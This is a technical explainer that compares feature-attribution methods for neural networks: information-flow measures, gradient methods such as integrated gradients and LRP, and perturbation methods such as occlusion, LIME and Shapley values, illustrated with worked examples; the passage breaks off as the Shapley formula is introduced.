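# Feature attribution from information-flow measures compared with gradient and perturbation methods

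## What attribution scores measure, and three meanings of information flow

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for its share in that output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or patches, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the picture. For a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution from data attribution, which credits training examples, and from component attribution, which credits neurons or other internal parts. Feature and component attribution can overlap, because some methods use the model's internal parts to score the input.

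The model is a function $f$, the input is a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and the output $f(x)$ is one number. Real models have many outputs, so the user picks one to explain, called the target. It might be the score for "dog" or the logit of one possible next token (a logit is a raw score, before the model converts its scores into probabilities). An attribution method returns $d$ numbers, one per feature.

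Many methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents a feature's absence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training set, or a blurred copy of the image. A neutral baseline is hard to find, since even an all-zero patch can depict something black. A method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. For example, if the model outputs 0.9 for a photograph and 0.1 for the baseline, the scores must sum to 0.8, but completeness alone doesn't determine how to divide that total among the features.

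### Three questions about a feature

Gradient methods measure how much the target changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. Perturbation methods measure how much the target changes when the feature is removed, which in practice means replacing it with a baseline value. Information-flow methods try to measure how much of the feature's information reaches the output.

These can give different answers for the same model without any of them being wrong. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ with a single feature, an input of 3 and a baseline of 0. The output is 1. Small changes to $x$ around 3 don't change the output, so the gradient is 0. Replacing $x$ with the baseline drops the output from 1 to 0, so the effect of removal is 1. From the output, we can tell only that $x$ was at least 1, since inputs of 3 and 5 give the same result, so the output preserves only some of the information in $x$. How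 much it preserves depends on which values $x$ could have taken, which affects neither the gradient nor the effect of removal.

The questions also differ in how much computation and access to the model they require. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, while removing features one at a time takes at least $d$ passes, as Zhang and colleagues note. Removal works without access to the model's internals, but tracing the information a feature carries usually requires it.

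### What there is to trace inside a network

Each layer of a neural network transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. In convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, a layer's output is a stack of feature maps. Each map is a grid whose cells hold the strength of a learned pattern at different locations in the image. The grid roughly preserves the image's layout, so an analyst can project measurements from a feature map back onto the image.

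A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a vector for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token on entry), and each layer adds its output, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into logits.

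Most components of a transformer process each position separately. Attention carries content between positions, using several heads in parallel. Each head first computes a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It then computes attention weights, which are positive and sum to one for each receiving position, and uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors. Finally, it multiplies that average by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of the receiving position. Elhage and colleagues describe moving information as the fundamental action of attention heads, which helps explain why the term "information flow" caught on.

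But attention weights alone are a poor measure of how much each token contributes, because the value vectors they multiply can differ in length. Suppose a position gives weight 0.8 to token A and 0.2 to token B, and A's value vector has length 1 while B's has length 10. Then A contributes a vector of length 0.8 to the weighted average and B contributes one of length 2, so B contributes two and a half times as much with a quarter of the weight. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

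### Bits, with two coins

Information theory has an exact meaning for "how much information", and it begins from uncertainty. The entropy of a random variable $M$ is

$$H(M) = -\sum_m p(m) \log_2 p(m),$$

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, because its result is never in doubt.

Mutual information, $I(M;Y) = H(M) - H(M \mid Y)$, is the average number of bits that knowing $Y$ gives about $M$. Conditional mutual information, $I(M;Y \mid Z)$, is the same quantity for an observer who already knows $Z$. It can detect dependence that mutual information misses. For example, if $M$ and $Z$ are independent fair coin flips and $Y$ records whether they differ, then $Y$ alone gives no information about $M$, so $I(M;Y) = 0$. $Z$ alone gives none either, but $Y$ and $Z$ together determine $M$, so $I(M;Y \mid Z) = 1$ bit. *Information Flow in Computational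 Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2020) uses this example to show that a message can cross a system even when no single wire, taken alone, carries information about it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_m P(m) \log_2 \frac{P(m)}{Q(m)}.$$

Before we look at the coin, the probabilities of heads and tails are $Q = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. After we see heads, they are $P = (1, 0)$, and the KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Seeing tails also gives 1 bit. This divergence can be computed for a single outcome, and mutual information is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

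### Three things called information flow

In Shannon's sense, information flow is mutual information between a variable of interest and the signals that travel through a system. Venkatesh and colleagues use this sense, and observe that neuroscientists use the phrase in two ways. Sometimes they mean information about a particular variable (the "message"), and sometimes they mean only that one brain area drives another. Venkatesh and colleagues define only the flow of a message, using conditional mutual information.

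However, Shannon flow requires a message that varies. When one fixed photograph passes through an ordinary trained network, every activation is a constant with entropy 0, so the mutual information is 0 on every connection. Shannon flow therefore describes a network together with a population of inputs, whereas attribution is about explaining a single case. A bank could use Shannon flow to measure how much a layer reveals about applicants' sex across all applicants, but not, without further work, to explain why one particular applicant was refused.

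Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, avoid this problem by adding the missing randomness. Their method, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), mixes noise into a feature map, and the mixture is optimized to find the noisiest one that still lets the network classify the image well. For each location they then compute the KL divergence between the noisy activation for this image and pure noise, which gives a number of bits for a single input. In their heatmap for a picture of monkeys, the faces get up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree gets close to none.

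These scores do measure information in bits, but in a network with added noise. Schulz and colleagues prove that a region with zero bits is not necessary for the prediction, but they note that the network may still use information from that region when no noise is added. A score of zero for the tree therefore guarantees that the network can do without the tree, but not that the network didn't use it.

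The third sense represents information flow as a graph, with a node for every token at every layer and an edge wherever one node feeds another. Each edge has a number, which is not measured in bits. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses the attention weight as this number and interprets it as the proportion of information that passes between two nodes. It combines the weights across layers by two procedures, attention rollout and attention flow, and cautions that the approximation involves many simplifying assumptions. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) introduces a method, abbreviated IFR, that scores each edge by how close its vector is to the sum it is part of.

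Such weights do not measure Shannon information, even roughly. Multiplying a vector by 0.5 loses no information, rounding aside, because doubling it recovers the original, so a weight of one half does not mean half the information. Information also doesn't have to be divided when it is sent along several paths. If two wires each carry the result of the same fair coin flip, each carries a full bit. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) treats it as a defect of raw attention graphs that what enters a node need not equal what leaves it, and reweights the edges until the two balance. That may be a sensible way to share out credit for an answer, but Shannon information is not conserved in this way.

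*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) compares attention weights with the mutual information between a model's hidden states and its output. When the attention weights are nearly equal, their rank order does not match the order by mutual information. The two orders are closer for some combinations of encoder and attention mechanism than for others.

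Most transformer methods called "information flow" produce graph weights of this sort. The related-work survey in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) has a section on token attribution and information flow, which mainly covers attention rollout, IFR, relevance propagation and an attention graph with capacities on its edges. Newer methods also produce graph weights. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) treats attention weights as electrical conductances and scores a token by its path of least resistance to the answer. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), a study of music models, weights an edge by how much the receiving vector shrinks without that edge's contribution. *LIG* (2026) is called an information-flow method but computes its layer-to-layer flow with integrated gradients, a gradient method that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input.

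Graph weights can still be good attributions, because a score can accurately predict the effect of replacing a token without measuring an amount of information. But a theorem about amounts of information doesn't justify a method whose scores don't measure them.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

Whatever the unit, the scores are supposed to accurately describe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people often conflate. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. They imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking heatmaps and distrusting the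 silly ones, even though neither kind would show how the model reached its output.

A heatmap can also look wrong but be faithful to the model. Schulz and colleagues describe a heatmap for a photograph of a locomotive that highlights the tracks but not the engine. The heatmap may be wrong, or the classifier may really recognise trains by their tracks, in which case anyone who rejects the heatmap loses the most useful information it offers. Looking more closely at the picture will not settle which explanation is right. The difference can matter legally. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses the notices in which American lenders must state their principal reasons for turning down an applicant. A plausible reason that the model never used would defeat the purpose of such a notice.

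Ordinary models have no known correct attributions to check scores against. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot supply them, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. When people label the important words in a text, they record what a model ought to use, which may differ from what it does use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says the difficulty arises because the model's decision process is not directly observable, which leaves researchers with proxies.

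That diagnosis seems incomplete. Anyone with a network's files can inspect its weights and activations, but the trouble would remain even if somebody understood all of them. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two switches is on, and we want to explain its output when both are on, using both off as the baseline. Removing either switch alone changes nothing, so each gets a score of 0. Turning on either switch from the baseline produces the whole output, so each gets a score of 1. Requiring completeness and equal treatment gives each a score of 0.5. Knowing exactly how the model works doesn't settle which of these scores is correct.

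Sarpong and Commey therefore hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) infer from the disagreement between methods that some of them must be unfaithful. They state that this inference depends on the existence of a unique faithful attribution, which the two switches give us reason to doubt. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the concept of faithfulness is itself incomplete, because the shared requirement that an explanation "accurately reflects the model" leaves several choices open. They prove that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

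Researchers can construct artificial data in which they know which features matter, but Deng and colleagues find no evaluation strategy of any kind that the field widely accepts as objective. Jacovi and Goldberg would stop judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs, and a determined critic will always find one. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is, for a given model and task or in a given region of the input space, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

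## Gradient methods, from saliency to integrated gradients and relevance propagation

A single backward pass through a network gives the slope of the target with respect to every feature at once. The simplest gradient method, the saliency map, scores feature $i$ by the size of that slope:

$$\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The absolute value discards the sign, so the map doesn't distinguish evidence for a dog from evidence against one. For this reason, Ancona et al. (2017) left saliency maps out of their comparison in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

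Input times gradient keeps the gradient's sign and multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, giving $x_i \, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. Ancona and colleagues motivate the multiplication with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next euro should go into the second investment. But if the person has put 10,000 into the first and 500 into the second, the products are 10,500 and 5,000, so the first accounts for more of the total. In a linear model, the product also equals the drop in output when we set the feature to zero. Deep networks are nonlinear, which causes most of the problems with gradient methods.

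SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input, each with its own random noise $\varepsilon_k$ of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Averaging the gradient over enough noisy copies of the input gives the gradient of a blurred version of $f$. The map therefore describes this blurred model, and the noise level $\sigma$ determines how blurred it is.

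Integrated gradients (IG), from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The proof that IG satisfies completeness is short. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule,

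$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the IG scores sum to $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$.

Programs approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in output and using more points if they don't. The method also helped them find faults in models. A question classifier treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture.

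### Relevance propagation as a changed backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also runs backwards through the network, with different arithmetic. It gives the target a relevance equal to its own value, then splits each neuron's relevance among the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\sum_k z_{kj})}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}.$$

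Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a neuron with relevance 2 received contributions of 3 and −1, its inputs get relevance 3 and −1. The relevance in each layer should sum to the output, a guiding principle called conservation. Relevance passes through activation functions unchanged, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains.

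Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with this rule is input times gradient with one substitution. Where the ordinary backward pass multiplies by the slope $\phi'(z)$ of an activation function, LRP multiplies by the ratio $\phi(z)/z$. For the common activation function ReLU, which is $\max(0,z)$, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the neuron is on and both 0 when it is off. So if a network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the two methods give the same scores. For the sigmoid function, the slope and the ratio can differ greatly. At $z = 0.01$, the slope is about 0.25 and the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful scores on networks with such functions.

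A related method, DeepLIFT, uses the ratio of differences from a baseline, $(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))/(z-z')$, where $z$ is a neuron's input and $z'$ is its input when the network receives the baseline.

### Attention and the softmax

Attention complicates this scheme because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. A head also computes a query and a key vector at each position, and takes the dot products of queries with keys to get a table of scores $Z$. Softmax turns each row of $Z$ into the attention weights $A$, and the head's weighted average is $O = AV$, where $V$ holds the value vectors.

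*XAI for Transformers* (2022) reports that conservation can fail badly in transformers, and proposes detaching part of the forward computation, which means treating it as constant on the backward pass. The resulting method, CP-LRP, detaches the attention weights, so all the relevance at $O$ goes to $V$ and none to the softmax, the queries or the keys. A token therefore gets no credit for directing attention to another token.

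AttnLRP instead gives half the relevance to $A$ and half to $V$, and continues through the softmax with a linear approximation. For one row of the table,

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k}\Big).$$

Suppose two tokens each have a score of 2, and so a weight of 0.5, and their weights have received relevance 6 and 2. The scores then get $2(6-4) = 4$ and $2(2-4) = -4$, which sum to zero even though eight units of relevance went into the softmax step. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, acknowledge that AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation, but chose it because it had outperformed other methods in faithfulness tests. They used it to explain why language models preferred a wrong token to a right one, on prompts that averaged more than 12,000 tokens in one benchmark. The attribution scores were informative for some failures but not for others.

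*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces much of AttnLRP's error to the softmax step. When several tokens have large but similar scores, attention looks flat and the local slope carries little signal, even though removing one of the tokens could change the output a lot. On one sentiment dataset, AttnLRP's attributions had a correlation of 0.22 with the effect of removing each token, compared with 0.52 for CP-LRP. On a dataset of longer texts, the two correlations were nearly equal.

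Splitting relevance in half at every product also makes the scores depend on how the network groups the factors. You et al. take the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. The two networks give the same output for every input, so their behaviour cannot justify the difference. Sundararajan et al. require attributions to be equal in such cases and call this requirement implementation invariance. IG satisfies it because it uses only gradients of the function itself. With a baseline of zero, IG gives each factor 8 in both networks.

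This is a defect in AttnLRP if the user wants to know what the output depends on, but a user asking about the computation inside the network might accept different attributions for different computations.

### Saturation

The earlier function $\min(x,1)$ can be written as a network with one neuron, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at a baseline of 0 to 1 at an input of 2, but the gradient at the input is again 0, and so is input times gradient. LRP also gives 0, because the neuron is off and the whole output is assigned to the constant 1 in the formula. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives only about 0.02, because the slope is nonzero only for the roughly 2% of noisy copies that fall below 1.

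IG does better. The point at position $\alpha$ on the line is $2\alpha$, and the slope there is 1 while $\alpha < \tfrac12$ and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is $\tfrac12$. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$. A sum over five points gives 0.8, and one over 25 points gives 0.96, so checking completeness can reveal that a sum is too coarse. DeepLIFT also gives 1, in a single step, by multiplying its ratio at the neuron, $(0-1)/(-1-1) = \tfrac12$, by the same distance.

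But in this example, all of IG's credit comes from inputs between 0 and 1, and none from inputs near the one we wanted to explain. For a photograph and a black baseline, the corresponding inputs are darkened copies of the photograph. We may learn little about how the network handled the original from how it responds to these copies.

Softmax also saturates when one token holds nearly all the attention, so small changes to the scores hardly change the weights. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes GIM, a method that halves the scores for the softmax's backward pass, which flattens the weights. With two tokens and a weight of 0.99 on one of them, this makes the slope roughly four times larger. However, this is the slope of a flatter softmax than the one the model used, and the amount of flattening is a free choice.

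### Shattered gradients

Ancona and colleagues noticed that gradient heatmaps of an image classifier vary much more from pixel to pixel than heatmaps made by covering patches of the image. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf write the gradient of a ReLU network as a product of weight matrices and masks that mark which neurons in each layer are on. A slight change to the input can switch many neurons on or off, which changes the gradient sharply even though the output barely changes. Researchers call such gradients shattered.

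A smooth function with two features can show the same effect:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin\big(1000(x_1-x_2)\big).$$

For practical purposes the output is just $x_1$, since changing $x_2$ alone moves it by at most 0.02. But at the input (1, 1), the gradients are 11 for $x_1$ and −10 for $x_2$. If we lower $x_2$ by 0.003, they become about −9 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$.

SmoothGrad was designed for this problem. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and enough noisy copies, it gives almost exactly 1 and 0. For a real network, $\sigma$ is hard to choose, because too little noise leaves the speckle in place and too much blurs out real detail. SmoothGrad doesn't satisfy completeness either, so its attributions can't be checked by adding them up.

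IG doesn't necessarily help. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), $x_1 - x_2$ stays at 0, so the gradients stay at 11 and −10, which are also the IG scores. Their errors cancel, so they sum to 1, as completeness requires. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives 1.008 and −0.008, which also sum to 1 and are far more sensible.

Several methods therefore change the path. Guided IG moves the features with the smallest gradients first. Other methods route the path through the internal space of a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic, but this requires training a second model. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs neither repeated gradient searches nor a second model. They argue that the straight path adds fine texture at the same rate as large shapes, and that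 the texture causes erratic gradients before the image shows anything recognisable.

Spectral IG uses singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns $u_iv_i^\top$ with sizes $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. The path brings in the large patterns first:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\,\lambda_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $\phi_i$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over an interval of length $\omega$ that starts at $\alpha = (1-\omega)(1-\lambda_i/\lambda_1)$. With the recommended $\omega = 0.4$, the largest pattern enters between $\alpha = 0$ and 0.4, a pattern half its size between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest patterns between 0.6 and 1. Setting $\omega = 1$ recovers ordinary IG.

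Completeness still holds, since the proof works for any smooth path between the same endpoints. The method takes about 16% more computing time, and Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better benchmark scores on images. They note that their optimality result concerns how well each partial image approximates the full one, and doesn't guarantee faithful attributions. In a small trial on text, the method approached IG's performance only when $\omega$ was large, which makes the two methods nearly the same.

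A cleaner map may also be less faithful, because fine texture should get credit if the model relies on it. Image networks can depend heavily on texture. Sixt and colleagues recount that a picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant gets classified as an elephant.

### The choice of baseline and path

IG's attributions depend on the baseline even in simple cases. In the saturation example, a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 1, a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0. The factor $(x_i - x_i')$ also makes the attribution zero wherever the input equals the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get zero attribution, even if the model recognises a black cat by its colour.

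Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a near-zero output and conveys no signal. A near-zero output isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions computed from that baseline would then reflect the peculiarities of the picture. Black images and random noise both follow the advice but can produce different attribution maps. For text, the usual baseline is a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

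Expected gradients removes the dependence on a single arbitrary baseline by averaging over many baselines drawn from data, but the result then depends on which data are used. Arora and colleagues instead pair each prompt with a specific alternative prompt. This gives the score a clear meaning, as a share of the difference between two known outputs, but it only helps when a natural alternative exists. Sarpong and Commey treat baseline sensitivity as the result of not specifying the question an attribution is meant to answer. Stating the baseline tells readers which question a heatmap answers, but they may still disagree about whether it was the right one.

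The path matters for the same reason. Take $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line, $x_1$ is the smaller, so IG gives it the whole output of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. If we raise $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, the output rises only during the second stage, and $x_2$ gets everything. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averaging over several paths can also do this, and one such average gives each feature here a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either IG's result or this even split seems somewhat subjective.

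### Backward rules that lose the later layers

Some methods change the backward pass more drastically than the LRP rule above. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and one version of LRP use the $z^+$ rule, which keeps only positive contributions and rescales them to sum to one. This often produces a clean heatmap that outlines the object. However, Sixt and colleagues found that such heatmaps hardly depend on the network's later layers, which distinguish a cat from a dog.

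Each layer's backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. Suppose every layer uses

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Relevance that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.504, 0.496) after three. Relevance that starts as (0, 1) becomes (0.496, 0.504) after three layers, so the explanations for "cat" and "dog" are almost the same by then.

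Real networks behave this way too. Sixt and colleagues compared the heatmap for the correct class with one for a random class, using 200 ImageNet pictures and two standard classifiers. For the affected methods, the two heatmaps were almost identical. Randomizing the later layers also leaves these methods' heatmaps much the same, when it should change them. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed for so long partly because most test pictures contain only one object, so a heatmap that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

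Negative relevance prevents the collapse. With 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, the relevance still sums to one, but the gap between the two explanations doubles at every layer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the LRP rule given earlier, which keeps negative contributions. Escaping the collapse this way seems to add noise, since versions of LRP that weight negative contributions heavily enough to do so gave rather noisy maps.

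Composite LRP, one of the repairs, uses the signed rule in the last few layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional layers below. The last layers can then brighten or dim whole regions of the heatmap but can't change the detail within them, and in one of the two networks they couldn't do even that. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the differences between classes easier to see, but Sixt and colleagues find the same collapse underneath. DeepLIFT passed their tests because it lets positive and negative relevance mix, and it collapsed when they removed the mixing. But DeepLIFT breaks completeness when a network multiplies two signals, as Ancona and colleagues showed, and attention does this constantly.

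*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that heatmaps from modified backpropagation methods represent the input information used in a decision, rather than scores of the inputs. This may explain why they look so much like the object in the image. The paper also acknowledges that they aren't attributions in the ordinary sense.

### Gradients on a language model's internal activations

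Researchers who study language models often want scores for internal components as well as for tokens. Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its activation on one prompt, $b$, with its activation on another, $s$, and recording the change in the target $\ell$. This takes a forward pass for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, scoring an activation $h$ by

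$$\big(h(b) - h(s)\big)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}\Big|_{b}.$$

Arora and colleagues point out that attribution patching is input times gradient, with the other prompt as the baseline. It is also IG with a single step, which evaluates the gradient only at the input, so it has the same saturation problem. In the example above, replacing 2 with 0 changes the output by 1, but attribution patching estimates a change of 0.

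Integrated gradients with multiple steps has two common forms for internal components. One multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient along the line of inputs. The other, called conductance, multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step and sums the products. Only conductance follows from the chain rule, because an activation may change at an uneven rate even when the input changes steadily. For example, if an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the line, where the gradient is 2, and stays constant in the second half, where the gradient is 0, conductance gives 2 and the simpler form gives 1.

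Arora and colleagues nevertheless find that the two forms "strongly agree" on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tasks for locating the components behind a behaviour. They infer that activations in transformer language models change fairly evenly as the input moves along the line. Both forms use the same baseline and straight line, so their agreement is not evidence that scores from different baselines or paths would match.

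## Perturbation methods, from occlusion to Shapley sampling

Perturbation methods change the input and measure the effect on the output, which gradient and information-flow methods don't do. Ancona and colleagues point out that a score from a backward pass is hard to relate to any particular change in the output. A perturbation score is easier to interpret because it measures how much the output dropped when we replaced a specific part of the input.

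### Occlusion and blank-out

To occlude an image, we cover one patch with a fixed colour, run the model on the altered picture and subtract the new output from the original one. We record the difference at the patch's position, move the window and repeat until we have covered the whole image. The score for patch $i$ is

$$f(x) - f(x_{[i \to x_i']}),$$

where the second term is the output after the fill value $x_i'$ replaces the patch.

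*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image with a grey square and measured how the classifier's output changed. Covering the face of a Pomeranian photographed with a ball sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in a late layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong internal response to a region therefore doesn't show that the output depends on it.

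Occlusion also works when gradients are shattered. For the function $x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000(x_1-x_2))$, whose gradients at (1, 1) were 11 and −10, occlusion with a baseline of zero gives 1.008 and −0.008. Ancona and colleagues show that a feature's occlusion score equals its value times its average gradient as that feature alone moves from zero to its value, so the ripples cancel in the average.

Blank-out is the version for text. We replace a word with a placeholder such as UNK, short for "unknown", and record the drop in the target. Leave-one-out deletes the word or passage instead. For a language model with context $C$, question $X$ and response $Y$, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score of passage $c_i$ as

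$$\log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, X).$$

If deleting a passage halves the probability of the response, the passage's score is $\log 2$. Deletion shifts all later tokens to new positions, while replacing the passage with a placeholder keeps their positions but adds a strange word.

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by changing the attention scores instead of the text. It multiplies a token's attention scores by 0.1 before the softmax, in every layer and head, and measures how much harder the target becomes to predict. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", suppressing "burgers" has the largest effect on the prediction "fries". However, the multiplication only suppresses a token where its scores are positive. It moves negative scores closer to zero, which raises the token's attention weight.

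Perturbation methods don't require access to a model's internals, but they still depend on which outputs are available. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that leave-one-out requires probabilities that commercial services typically don't return.

### LIME fits a line to many masked inputs

Removing features one at a time doesn't reveal how they act together. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), masks many at once. It divides a text into words, or an image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. For each sample it keeps a random subset of these features, masks the rest and runs the model. A list $z$ of ones and zeros records which features it kept. LIME then fits a linear model

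$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,x_z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $x_z$ is the masked input and $D$ is its distance from the original. The weights $\pi(z)$ favour samples close to the original, and the user limits how many coefficients can be nonzero. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions. Unlike an occlusion score, a coefficient isn't the measured effect of any single intervention. It summarises thousands of them, and the summary is only as good as the linear fit.

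The number of model runs equals the number of samples, which the user chooses. The LIME paper timed the method with 5,000 samples on a random forest and used 15,000 in its main experiments. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes. Because the sampling is random, repeated runs can give different scores. The LIME paper describes the method as fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that sampling can leave statistical uncertainty in the explanations.

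LIME can still expose serious faults. One text classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. However, masking can only reveal the effect of the parts it masks. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", masking superpixels cannot explain the label, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

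### Shapley values average over all the contexts

Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 when we mask both words of "not good", 2 for "good" alone, −0.5 for "not" alone and −1.5 for the full phrase. Removing "good" raises the output from −1.5 to −0.5, so its occlusion score is −1. The score for "not" is −3.5. The two scores sum to −4.5, although the output for the full phrase is only 1.5 below the fully masked output.

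Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. "Good" contributes 2 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, so its score is 0.5. "Not" contributes −0.5 if it is added first and −3.5 if it is added second, so its score is −2. The scores sum to −1.5, as completeness requires. "Good" now has a positive score because half of its average comes from the case where "not" is absent.

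In general, let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Feature $i$ gets

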